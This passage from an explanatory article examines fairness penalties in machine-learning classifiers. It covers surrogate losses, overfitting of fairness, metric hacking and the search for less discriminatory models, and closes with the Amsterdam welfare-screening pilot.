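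*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) compared surrogates with the true gap on toy data similar to those of Lohaus and colleagues (2020). With two features, a straight-line classifier has only a slope and an intercept, so one plot can show the true flag-rate gap for a range of lines. Neither a linear surrogate nor one that is flat on one side of the threshold and sloped on the other reproduced that plot accurately. The paper's proposed surrogate, tanh(*c*·max(0, *f*)), where *f* is the distance above the threshold and *c* a small constant, came closer. It is zero for everyone below the threshold, so it would detect the gap in both penalised versions in the table. It could still miss a gap if A's 20 flagged people scored just above the threshold and B's ten scored far above it.

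A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, allows a firmer guarantee. Suppose every person's value lies within γ of 0 or 1, so nobody is near the threshold, and the groups' average values differ by at most ε. A theorem that Khatti and colleagues adapt from earlier work limits the flag-rate gap to ε + γ. That limit is slightly too tight. If everyone in group B has a value of 0.1, while one ninth of group A has 0.9 and the rest have 0, both averages are 0.1. Then ε is 0 and γ is 0.1, but the flag rates differ by about 11 percentage points, more than the 10 the theorem allows. The correct limit is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is nearly the same when γ is small.

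The condition that nobody is near the threshold is hard to meet, because those are the people whose flags a penalty can change most easily. Khatti and colleagues push values towards 0 and 1 by steepening the curve, for example by multiplying its input by ten. The steeper curve measures the gap more accurately but gives training less guidance, because its slope falls from 2.5 at the threshold to about 0.0005 one unit away. They found that this did not make training harder with their own algorithm, which imposes the surrogate as a hard limit instead of a penalty. The theorem does not cover a linear surrogate, which has no upper or lower bound.

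### What the consistency results prove

A surrogate that measures the gap inaccurately for some models may still lead training to the right one. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* works out when this happens. The property, called Fisher consistency, means that with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, minimising the surrogate objective gives the same flags as minimising the true objective, which counts errors and differences in flag rates directly.

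Let *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>−1</sub> be the fit losses for true cases and for everyone else, as functions of the score, and let *L̄*<sub>1</sub> and *L̄*<sub>−1</sub> be the fairness surrogate's values for the two groups. The theorem assumes that all four are convex and have a slope at the threshold (a score of zero), and that the combined objective is strictly convex and has a lower limit for every combination of risk and group probability it covers. Call the slopes of the two fit losses at the threshold *a* and *b*, and those of the two fairness functions *c* and *d*, in the same order. Under statistical parity, consistency then holds if and only if

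$$a < b$$

$$a-b=c-d$$

$$\alpha a+(1-\alpha)\,b=\lambda\left[\bar\alpha c+(1-\bar\alpha)\,d\right]$$

Here α is the probability above which flagging is worthwhile, and ᾱ is the equivalent for the fairness term. The first condition makes higher scores suit true cases better than other cases, and the third puts the threshold in the right place. The second condition has no counterpart in ordinary classification. If the fairness slopes differed by twice as much as the fit slopes, and the third condition still held, training would solve the problem for 2λ instead of λ. A developer who finds λ by trial and error would hardly notice, but one who sets it from an agreed trade-off rate would get the wrong detector.

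For logistic regression with a linear penalty, a method from Zafar and colleagues' line of work, the conditions hold up to a certain λ. Up to that λ, the shortfall in the true objective is at most the square root of half the shortfall in the surrogate objective. Training to within 0.02 of the surrogate's minimum therefore guarantees a true shortfall of at most 0.1. Guaranteeing a true shortfall of at most 0.01 requires training to within 0.0002.

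This is consistent with the table above. The guarantee covers the blend of errors and unfairness at a given λ, so it does not imply that zero covariance means equal flag rates. It also assumes an unrestricted family of models, which no real developer has.

The limit on λ matters more for detectors than its technical origin suggests. For a person with logit *t*, the combined objective is

$$\ln(1+e^t)-S\,t, \qquad S=\eta-\lambda(\bar\eta-\pi)$$

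where η is the person's probability of being a true case, η̄ is their probability of belonging to one of the groups, given their features, and π is that group's share of the population. The best score exists only if *S* lies between 0 and 1. Take someone with a 10% risk and a 70% chance of belonging to a group that makes up half the population. Their *S* reaches zero at λ = 0.5. Beyond that, the objective keeps falling as their score heads towards minus infinity, and no best model exists. For someone with a 1% risk, the limit would be 0.05. The most extreme person sets the limit for everybody, so a detector for a rare condition leaves little room for this penalty. In the paper's simulation the limit was 1.18. The shortfall in the true objective stayed small below it and rose steeply above it.

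A test on 150,000 consumer credit records followed a similar course. The detector was a support vector machine that predicted serious late payment, and the penalty compared true-positive rates for borrowers under 25 with those for everyone else. With no penalty, the gap was 12.7 points. At λ = 0.9 it was 0.15 points, with almost no change in the cost of errors. At λ = 2 it was 48.9 points. Like the kidney study's penalty, this one can keep falling after the gap has closed and reversed, because it rewards higher scores for the younger group without limit. The fit term resists only up to a fixed strength, and past that point the scores drift. (The low point is also less exact than it looks. Only about 217 of the late payers were under 25, so a single one of them moves the group's true-positive rate by nearly half a point.)

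### Fairness that holds only on the training data

Even an accurate surrogate measures the gap only on the training data. A large neural network can fit those data so closely that it makes few errors in any group, which leaves the penalty with almost no gap to correct.

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a network to find five conditions on chest X-rays and penalised it for differences between men and women. The table gives the gap in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions.

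| Penalty | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Statistical parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equalised odds, applied to the validation data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

Cherepanova and colleagues emphasise that two of the three training-set penalties left a larger test gap than no penalty did. But the test set had only 234 images, so chance could account for much of the increase. On the validation set, which had about 44,700 images, the gaps hardly changed. It is safer to conclude that the penalties did little to help new patients than that they did harm.

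Even when the penalty was applied to the validation data, the gap on those same data widened slightly, which suggests a poor surrogate as well as overfitting. For one condition, consolidation, the equal-loss penalty narrowed the test gap mainly by lowering the AUC for men from 0.90 to 0.84. The gaps between age groups widened at the same time, a pattern known as fairness gerrymandering.

Their face-recognition results are clearer. The original model recognised women less accurately than men, so they trained a network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 on photographs of people outside it. Accuracy for women outside the training set fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

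In another test, Cherepanova and colleagues altered the network's internal features until a second network could no longer tell men from women. By that measure, the model had become fair. Yet altering the features of women's images widened the accuracy gap from 4.6 points to 8.4. Altering those of men's images narrowed the gap to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell for both sexes.

### How much can the gap grow on new data?

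Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the gap on new data with the gap on the training data. Using the COMPAS records, they tested an ordinary network and networks trained under three different fairness penalties. All four had a larger gap on new data than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

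They also proved a bound on its expected size. In its simplest form, for statistical parity, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{1}{n_A+2}+\frac{1}{n_B+2}\right)^{2}\right] I}$$

where *n* is the number of people in the training data, and *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* are the numbers in each group. *I* is the mutual information between the trained model and the training data's features and group memberships, or roughly how much the model has memorised about them. The result holds for independent samples and any output between 0 and 1, so it covers flags as well as probabilities.

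When *I* = 1, the bound is about 6 percentage points with 1,000 people in each group, and about 17 with 1,800 in one group and 200 in the other. Much more unfairness can therefore go undetected in an unbalanced sample than in a balanced one of the same size.

For a large network, this version of the bound can be too loose to be useful, and *I* is hard to compute. Laakom and colleagues derive tighter versions that track the observed differences well, but these need pairs of records, with one record in each pair kept out of training. A developer with that much spare data could measure the gap directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining the gap than for estimating it.

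The explanation suggested a practical remedy, drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records and gender as the protected attribute, this cut the gap on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. For a third, the gap only fell from 0.136 to 0.126. Laakom and colleagues describe the improvement as an order of magnitude, which fits the first two penalties but not the third. However, a smaller gap does not show that a model still predicts well.

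### Collapse to one answer for everybody

The search for a good model can fail outright. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* includes an experiment on 2,102 loan applications by small businesses. The network predicted whether a business would default, and the penalty was the squared difference in average logits between rural and other businesses, and between new and established ones. The researchers repeated the experiment on 25 random splits of the data.

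They could not find a satisfactory λ. Small increases in λ often made the network predict that every business would default, or that none would. Changing the form of the penalty, for example from squared to absolute differences, did not change this. The size of the violation also varied widely between validation and test data. They reported only a model with λ = 1,000, which met every fairness constraint on every split, but its AUC was about 45% lower and its average precision about 55% lower. A detector whose AUC fell from 0.9 to chance would show a similar drop in AUC.

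This was a failure of optimisation. Two other methods in the experiment met the same fairness constraints with far better detection, so the constraints did not require detection to be this poor.

The rule for choosing λ can make such a failure look like a success. On two sets of face photographs, the researchers chose the smallest λ that satisfied the constraints. The limits on the difference in average logits were very tight, at 0.001 and 0.0001, and the rule gave values close to those of the deliberately strict model. On all five network designs, the models were about 50% accurate at judging whether a person was smiling and 55% accurate at judging whether they were over 30. A developer who looked only at the constraints would have approved all of these models, though a looser limit might have avoided the low accuracy.

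In another experiment, on employees' wages, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 increased the prediction error by 12% without satisfying any more of the ten constraints. On simulated data, some models that met the limit in validation broke it on the test data. Seven of the 11 violations were at least about seven times the permitted gap.

### Building the constraint into the network

The paper's alternative, which has no λ to tune, is a "fairness layer" at the end of the network. The layer takes the raw outputs for a batch of people and replaces them with the closest set of outputs that satisfies the constraint. The network trains through this layer, which removes any part of the training signal that would push the outputs past a limit they have already reached.

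The layer worked much better than the penalty. With the best network design, its accuracy was 92% on the smiling task and 81% on the age task. The layer had a smaller advantage over applying the same correction after ordinary training, averaging 1.5% in AUC on the loan data. On simulated data with tight limits on the range of predictions, it sometimes did worse than that simpler method.

The layer guarantees a limit on average scores, not on flag rates. In the example at the start of this section, the closest outputs with equal averages come from lowering every score in group A by 0.08 and raising every score in group B by 0.08. Both averages become 0.26, but no score crosses the threshold of 0.5, so the flag rates remain 20% and 10%. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* acknowledges that a constraint on flag rates would bring back the step function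 and make the layer impractical for many uses.

Shifting each group's scores by a constant is also equivalent to using a separate threshold for each group, so it requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision. Because the size of the shift depends on the batch, the same applicant could receive different scores on different days. For small batches, the paper uses a running penalty that grows when recent batches exceed the limit. Single batches may still exceed it, but the average violation approaches the permitted level as the number of batches grows.

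### When the penalty stops responding to λ

Even without a collapse, the fairness violation can change irregularly as λ increases. In Pfohl and colleagues' readmission models, it was larger at λ = 10 than at zero. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) report a milder case. They penalised distance covariance, which is zero only if predictions are completely independent of the protected attributes, so unlike ordinary covariance it would detect the differences in the opening example. The table gives validation results for their COMPAS models, averaged over ten runs, with sex, ethnicity and age as the protected attributes.

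| λ | Penalty | Divergence between subgroups' predictions | Share of variation between subgroups | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0133 | 0.194 | 34% | 0.2152 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.050 | 22% | 0.2169 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.032 | 17% | 0.2193 |
| 40 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 12% | 0.2215 |
| 80 | 0.0004 | 0.021 | 9% | 0.2239 |

Between λ = 20 and λ = 80, the penalty did not fall steadily, although the changes are too small to see at four decimal places. The other two fairness measures kept improving. Lee and colleagues attribute the irregularity mainly to numerical effects. They add that training does not minimise the penalty on the validation data, so the penalty need not fall there. This is plausible, because differences between samples can easily outweigh a quantity so close to zero.

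The penalty was a poor measure of fairness. At λ = 10 it had fallen by 94%, but the share of variation between subgroups had fallen by only about a third. After λ = 40 the penalty barely changed, while that share fell by another quarter.

A second penalty, which measured the joint dependence of predictions and all the protected attributes, behaved worse. The divergence between subgroups was lowest at λ = 40, at 0.0191, and was 0.0196 at λ = 80, while prediction error kept rising. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the link between age and ethnicity in the data. The joint penalty includes associations that no change in the predictions can remove, so a larger λ keeps pushing the model towards a target it cannot reach.

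## How can people make a model look fairer than it is?

Overfitting can inflate a model's fairness score, and so can people's choices about which groups to compare, which metric to report, which data to test on and which of many trained models to keep. Several of these choices raise the score without changing the model. The effect is the same whether or not anyone intends to deceive, and it matters for λ because developers choose λ by comparing these scores.

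### Testing until something looks fair

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares making a model look fairer than it is to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. In "intra-metric" fairness hacking, someone applies the same fairness metric to many attributes, such as age, sex and marital status, and reports the results that make the model look fair. In the "inter-metric" version, they keep the attribute the same and try many metrics.

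A test at the usual 5% level wrongly reports a gap one time in 20. With *n* independent tests of a model that has no gaps, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

A company under suspicion benefits when a test misses a real gap. Suppose its model has a real gap on every attribute and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the company runs *n* independent tests, the chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>.

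| Number of tests | 1 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 134 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps exist, but at least one test finds one | 5% | 23% | 46% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Every gap is real, but at least one test finds nothing | 20% | 67% | 93% | 99% | almost 100% |

(Attributes that overlap, such as age and widowhood, make these chances somewhat lower.)

Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a model that was right 75% of the time for everyone. Each attribute splits the people into two groups of about 50, so roughly 50 of the 1,000 attributes should show an error-rate gap above 17 points by chance.

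The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the overall chance of finding a gap that isn't real at or below 5%, but makes real gaps harder to establish. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a US medical survey to predict how much health care people use, and compared groups on 134 attributes. The gap in true-positive rates by race was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After correction for 134 tests, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4, so the gap was no longer significant. A 6.4-point gap in error rates also lost significance, but an 8.4-point gap in flag rates remained significant.

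Those intervals imply that one extra attribute would have been enough to make the first gap statistically insignificant, and about 70 for the second. A company could therefore add irrelevant attributes, apply the textbook correction and truthfully report no significant gap by race. Meding and Hagendorff recommend fixing the list of attributes before looking at the data, which would prevent this. Publishing the interval also helps, because a range that includes a 33-point gap is not evidence of fairness.

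No such correction exists for inter-metric hacking, because the metrics can truly conflict. On the same survey data, four of 12 metrics pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against black people. In a simulation where the model was far less accurate for one group, statistical parity still showed no significant difference. The metrics should not be counted like votes, because they are not all equally relevant. One of them, the difference in base rates, describes the data rather than the model. Meding and Hagendorff want developers to choose a metric in advance and justify it. They cite the COMPAS dispute as an illustration but do not accuse either side of hacking.

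### One model, many scores

Someone who has committed to a metric and an attribute still has a lot of freedom in how to run the analysis. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list every defensible choice in an analysis, run all the combinations and look at the whole spread of results.

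Their models predicted which Americans under 65 with low incomes had public health insurance. Nine design choices varied:

- which of race and sex to leave out as features
- which small racial groups to drop from the training data
- whether to rescale numerical features
- how to group ages
- how to group incomes
- how to encode categories as numbers
- which of four types of model to train
- how to balance the split between training and test data
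- where to set the threshold

Together these gave 61,440 combinations. Simson and colleagues scored each model by its equalised-odds difference, the larger of the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst.

The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly related to accuracy. The most influential choice was how to balance the training and test data, which few developers would connect with fairness. It accounted for 37% of the variation on its own and another 31% in combination with the threshold.

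Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and changed only how they evaluated them. They compared racial groups separately or merged all minorities into one, kept or excluded the smallest groups, and used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or people who had not served in the military. These choices gave 28 evaluations per model and 1,720,320 scores. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9, and for 5.8% the scores ranged from 0 to 1. A model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another.

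Merging groups is an easy way to hide a gap. If a detector finds 70% of true cases in the majority, 90% in one minority and 50% in another of the same size, the merged minority rate is 70% and the gap disappears. Keeping tiny groups separate can exaggerate a gap. When the groups were separate, the metric was the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data. A group with two true cases can only have a true-positive rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Much of the variation in the metric probably comes from a handful of people, in which case both the alarming and the perfect scores are unreliable.

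Simson and colleagues suggest publishing the spread of scores, which makes it harder to present a single flattering score as typical. This need not involve testing every combination of design choices, since testing a random 1% of them was almost as good as testing the full set for identifying the most important choices.

### Fair by sex, fair by race

A detector can also pass every test on the announced groups and fail badly on their combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. The detector flags all the black men and all the white women, and nobody else:

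| Flag rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The detector satisfies statistical parity exactly by sex and by race. If half the people in each of the four groups are true cases, it also satisfies equal opportunity. A penalty that adds the sex gap to the race gap would be zero, so no value of λ would push training away from this detector.

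Adding the four combinations to the penalty solves this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly: 18 yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144. A developer also cannot demand fairness for every possible group, because any imperfect detector is unfair to the group made up of the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only for groups that a simple rule can define using the protected attributes. They also multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. This stops two or three people from dominating the score, as they can with a largest-gap metric, but a 50-point gap for 1% of the population then counts for only half a point.

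Even checking a finished detector against so many groups is hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding the simple rule that best fits noisy data, and no known method does that quickly in every case. But ordinary learning methods often do it well enough in practice, and they used these methods to build a training procedure in which one algorithm improves the detector while another searches for the group it treats worst. On crime data with 18 protected attributes, the procedure roughly equalised false-positive rates across a very large family of groups, and the detector kept some predictive value.

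### When the best score requires picking the wrong people

Fairness researchers call it "cherry-picking" when a detector passes over the stronger candidates in a group and selects weaker ones. In *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, Favier and Calders (2024) give the example of an employer who hires the five best men and five random women. The numbers are equal, but the best women lose out, and the weaker hires may confirm a prejudice against women. They cite Goodhart's law and argue that optimisation can produce such a result without any bad intent.

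The longer paper, *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024), proves this using the mathematics of cake-cutting, in which several people share a cake and value its parts differently. Here the population is the cake, and the labels "flag" and "don't flag" are the people sharing it. A slice is worth more to "flag" if it contains more true cases, and more to "don't flag" if it contains more of everyone else. Each detector is one way to cut the cake and has two scores, the share of people correctly flagged and the share correctly left alone. A classical theorem shows that the achievable pairs of scores form a solid region with no dents. Detectors that apply a threshold to the true risk lie on its outer edge. A detector inside the region cherry-picks, because another detector would do better on both scores.

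A fairness requirement restricts each group to a line through its region. Under statistical parity, moving along the line towards the edge improves both numbers, so a best solution always lies on the edge, as the moved thresholds did. Equal opportunity works similarly. Under equal precision, moving along the line improves one number and worsens the other, so the location of the best point depends on how the developer measures performance, and it can be inside the region.

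Suppose that 60% of the flags in group A are frauds and the developer may not change them. In group B, the detector flags 100 people, of whom 80 are frauds. Lowering B's threshold might add 100 people, including 40 frauds, which brings precision to 60%. Flagging 33 people who are almost certainly innocent brings it to 60% as well, with 67 fewer investigations and no extra frauds found. If the performance measure is frauds found minus a cost per flag, the second option scores higher whenever a flag costs more than 0.6 of a fraud. (At that cost, flagging nobody in B scores higher still. Favier and Calders show that other performance measures can make cherry-picking the best option outright.)

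Favier and Calders prove only that, for precision and similar metrics, some division into groups and some performance measure will force cherry-picking. This is a narrower result than the paper's subtitle, "Fairness is NOT an Optimization Problem", suggests. They do not know how often this happens, though they expect it to be common where data on a minority are poor. The theorem does not cover their own hiring example, because an employer who needs equal numbers of men and women and wants good staff can hire the five best women.

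They advise developers to train an accurate, well-calibrated model first and then set a threshold for each group. They also warn that thresholds may not repair scores already optimised for fairness. If training has ranked deserving people below less deserving ones, the scores no longer show the true order, and nobody can see the cherry-picking. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the scores from an unpenalised model for comparison.

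### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A fairness score can also decide a lawsuit. In the United States, someone who challenges a lender, landlord or employer under disparate-impact law starts by showing that a practice produces unequal outcomes. The firm can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need, but the challenger can still win by producing an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller gap in outcomes. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that firms should have to search for such alternatives themselves and, when defending a model in court, show that their search was reasonable.

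Retraining a model with a different random seed can change the gap between groups while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, so the search for a fairer model often looks promising. But Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that measured results alone cannot identify a real alternative. As long as no two applicants are identical, some rule has perfect accuracy on one data set and no gap on another. For example, a lender could approve exactly those past applicants who are known to have repaid, and every recent applicant, but this rule would be useless for anyone new.

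Developers normally catch such rules by testing them on data that the model has not seen. A court may have no such data, because the challenger may have access to both the firm's development data and its later decisions. Laufer and colleagues therefore call for a standard of reasonableness, under which an alternative should count if a court can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. Applying this standard takes judgment. For example, if a challenger's elaborate neural network beats a firm's simple model on the existing data, the court has to ask whether the network has merely memorised those data.

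Laufer and colleagues also examine two defences that a firm might raise. One is that accuracy makes the gap unavoidable. Let a detector's usefulness be its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If randomised decisions are allowed, an equally useful detector with no flag-rate gap exists whenever the original's usefulness is at most

$$U^* = 1-\min\left(\frac{n_A}{n_+},\ \frac{n_B}{n_-}\right)(b_A-b_B)$$

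where *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* are the group sizes, *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> the numbers of true cases and others, and *b<sub>A</sub>* and *b<sub>B</sub>* the base rates, with *b<sub>A</sub>* the higher. For the original fraud detector from the earlier example, the limit is 0.94. That detector's usefulness was only 0.53, so the defence fails. The result gives the challenger little practical help, however, since the proof can build the alternative from the true outcomes. With the scores actually available, the best detector with no gap missed ten more frauds.

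The other defence is that searching for a less discriminatory model is too difficult. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But a firm that knew everyone's true risk could quickly get as close as it liked to the best model, so the difficulty can justify falling only slightly short of it.

### When the search finds luck

In practice, nobody knows the true risks, and a search for the fairest model can select for noise. Laufer and colleagues tested this by retraining models up to 100 times and keeping the one with the smallest gap on a separate evaluation set. On a large set of census incomes, this reduced the gap on new data for every type of model and also improved usefulness for one type. On the much smaller German Credit data set, it had no measurable effect. The chosen model had the smallest gap on new data about 1% of the time, as often as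 a random pick from 100 would.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the term "discrimination hacking" for selecting a model whose small gap between groups does not carry over to new people. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage applications, using a fairness toolkit to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this on ten random splits of the data. The last column shows the split most favourable to logistic regression.

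| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one split |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

A lender that published only that split could present the worst type of model as the best. The choice of location can mislead in a similar way. In another test, a logistic regression had a gap of 8.7 points in the county that contains Boston and 30.6 points in a more rural area nearby.

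Black and colleagues note that courts have long asked people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance. They argue that firms claiming to be fair should meet the same standard by providing results from several data splits, confidence intervals and a record of every model tried. They also suggest that regulators test models on a population the firm has not seen. These proposals seem sensible, but a rejected model in the record is weak evidence of bad faith, because Laufer and colleagues note that even firms that search honestly often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory.

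American regulators and courts have given no consistent answer on when a firm may stop searching for a less discriminatory model, according to Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They propose that a firm state in advance what it costs to train another model and what a smaller gap is worth, then keep training until the expected benefit of one more model falls below its cost. Nobody knows that benefit exactly, so their algorithm calculates an upper limit on it, which holds with high probability even though the firm looks at the results to decide when to stop. On credit and housing data, the true gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a firm could search that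 procedure thoroughly and still overlook better data or a better choice of features.

### Tests that reward treating everyone alike

People can also make a model look fair by choosing a test that ignores the hard cases. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model that always answers "no difference" would get a perfect score on many such tests, much as a constant predictor satisfies equalised odds.

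Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. One asks which item a shop with a no-hats rule may forbid an interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the right answer is the cap. Other questions ask which of two remarks is more harmful, a judgement that content moderators make daily. "Difference awareness" is the share of questions calling for different treatment that a model gets right. "Contextual awareness" falls when a model also distinguishes between groups where it should not. A model that guesses scores about a third on both measures.

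GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b were the fairest of ten models on popular existing tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Half of the new tests depend on contestable values, such as whether one group deserves more help in entering an occupation, so a low score on those may reflect disagreement rather than error. Low scores on the other half, which test facts, are harder to explain that way. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the more capable of the ten were no better than the others at difference awareness.

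When Wang and colleagues gave models four standard fairness instructions, such as a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

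## What happened when live systems were tuned to a fairness measure?

Most of the evidence so far comes from stored data, where a bad model harms nobody. Outsiders have also examined two live systems tuned to a fairness metric. One screened welfare applications in Amsterdam, and the other changed who saw certain advertisements on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. Amsterdam reweighted its training data and Meta adjusted bids in an auction, so neither case directly tests a penalty weight λ. But in both, a fairness metric became a target the project had to meet.

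### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

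The fullest technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and had the city run tests on the data. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type designed to show how each feature affects the score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

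The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. It admitted that this label left room for subjective judgement.

The city chose the false-positive share as its fairness metric, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that groups should bear equally. A perfect detector always satisfies this metric, though it can fail statistical parity. However, a detector that flags nobody also satisfies it.

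Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model, apart from the base rates, which follow from the other rows:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False-positive share (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

By the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse, but by the false-positive rate they fared 70% worse. The two are linked by

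$$\text{false-positive share} = \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})$$

so a group with a higher base rate has fewer people whom the model could wrongly flag. Cutting the non-Dutch share to 13.7% would have satisfied the city's metric. Yet a non-Dutch applicant whose case did not merit investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

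### A mirror image of the caseworkers

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, the Pulitzer Center reports. The city then measured its own caseworkers in the same way. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more Dutch nationals and more women.

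The training data may explain this, because it contained only people whom the city had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers sent Dutch nationals and women to the investigators on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found anything, and a model trained on the results would rate men and foreign nationals as riskier. This is conjecture, but it would also explain why non-Dutch applicants have the higher base rate in the table.

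To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. In the standard version of this method, the weights remove any link between group and label. Suppose the data held 100 people from each group, with 60 positive labels in the non-Western group and 45 in the Western group. Each non-Western positive would count as 0.875 of a case and each Western positive as about 1.17, giving each group a weighted total of 52.5 positives. The model would then gain nothing from a feature that only tracked nationality. This corrects an error if the original difference came from caseworkers' habits, but removes accurate information if the difference was real.

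After the reweighting, people with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same false-positive share in the city's tests. The model also seemed better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny, with a 20% gain in accuracy in internal tests. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

Other measures had got worse. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false-positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. Narrowing one gap does not always widen another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

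Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had argued in a letter to officials that reweighting by migration background would not protect combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background. He added that biases against such groups would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, this time with real consequences. (The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register lists the pilot as running from April to July.)

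The gaps returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to the investigators than the caseworkers had, though its purpose was to send fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

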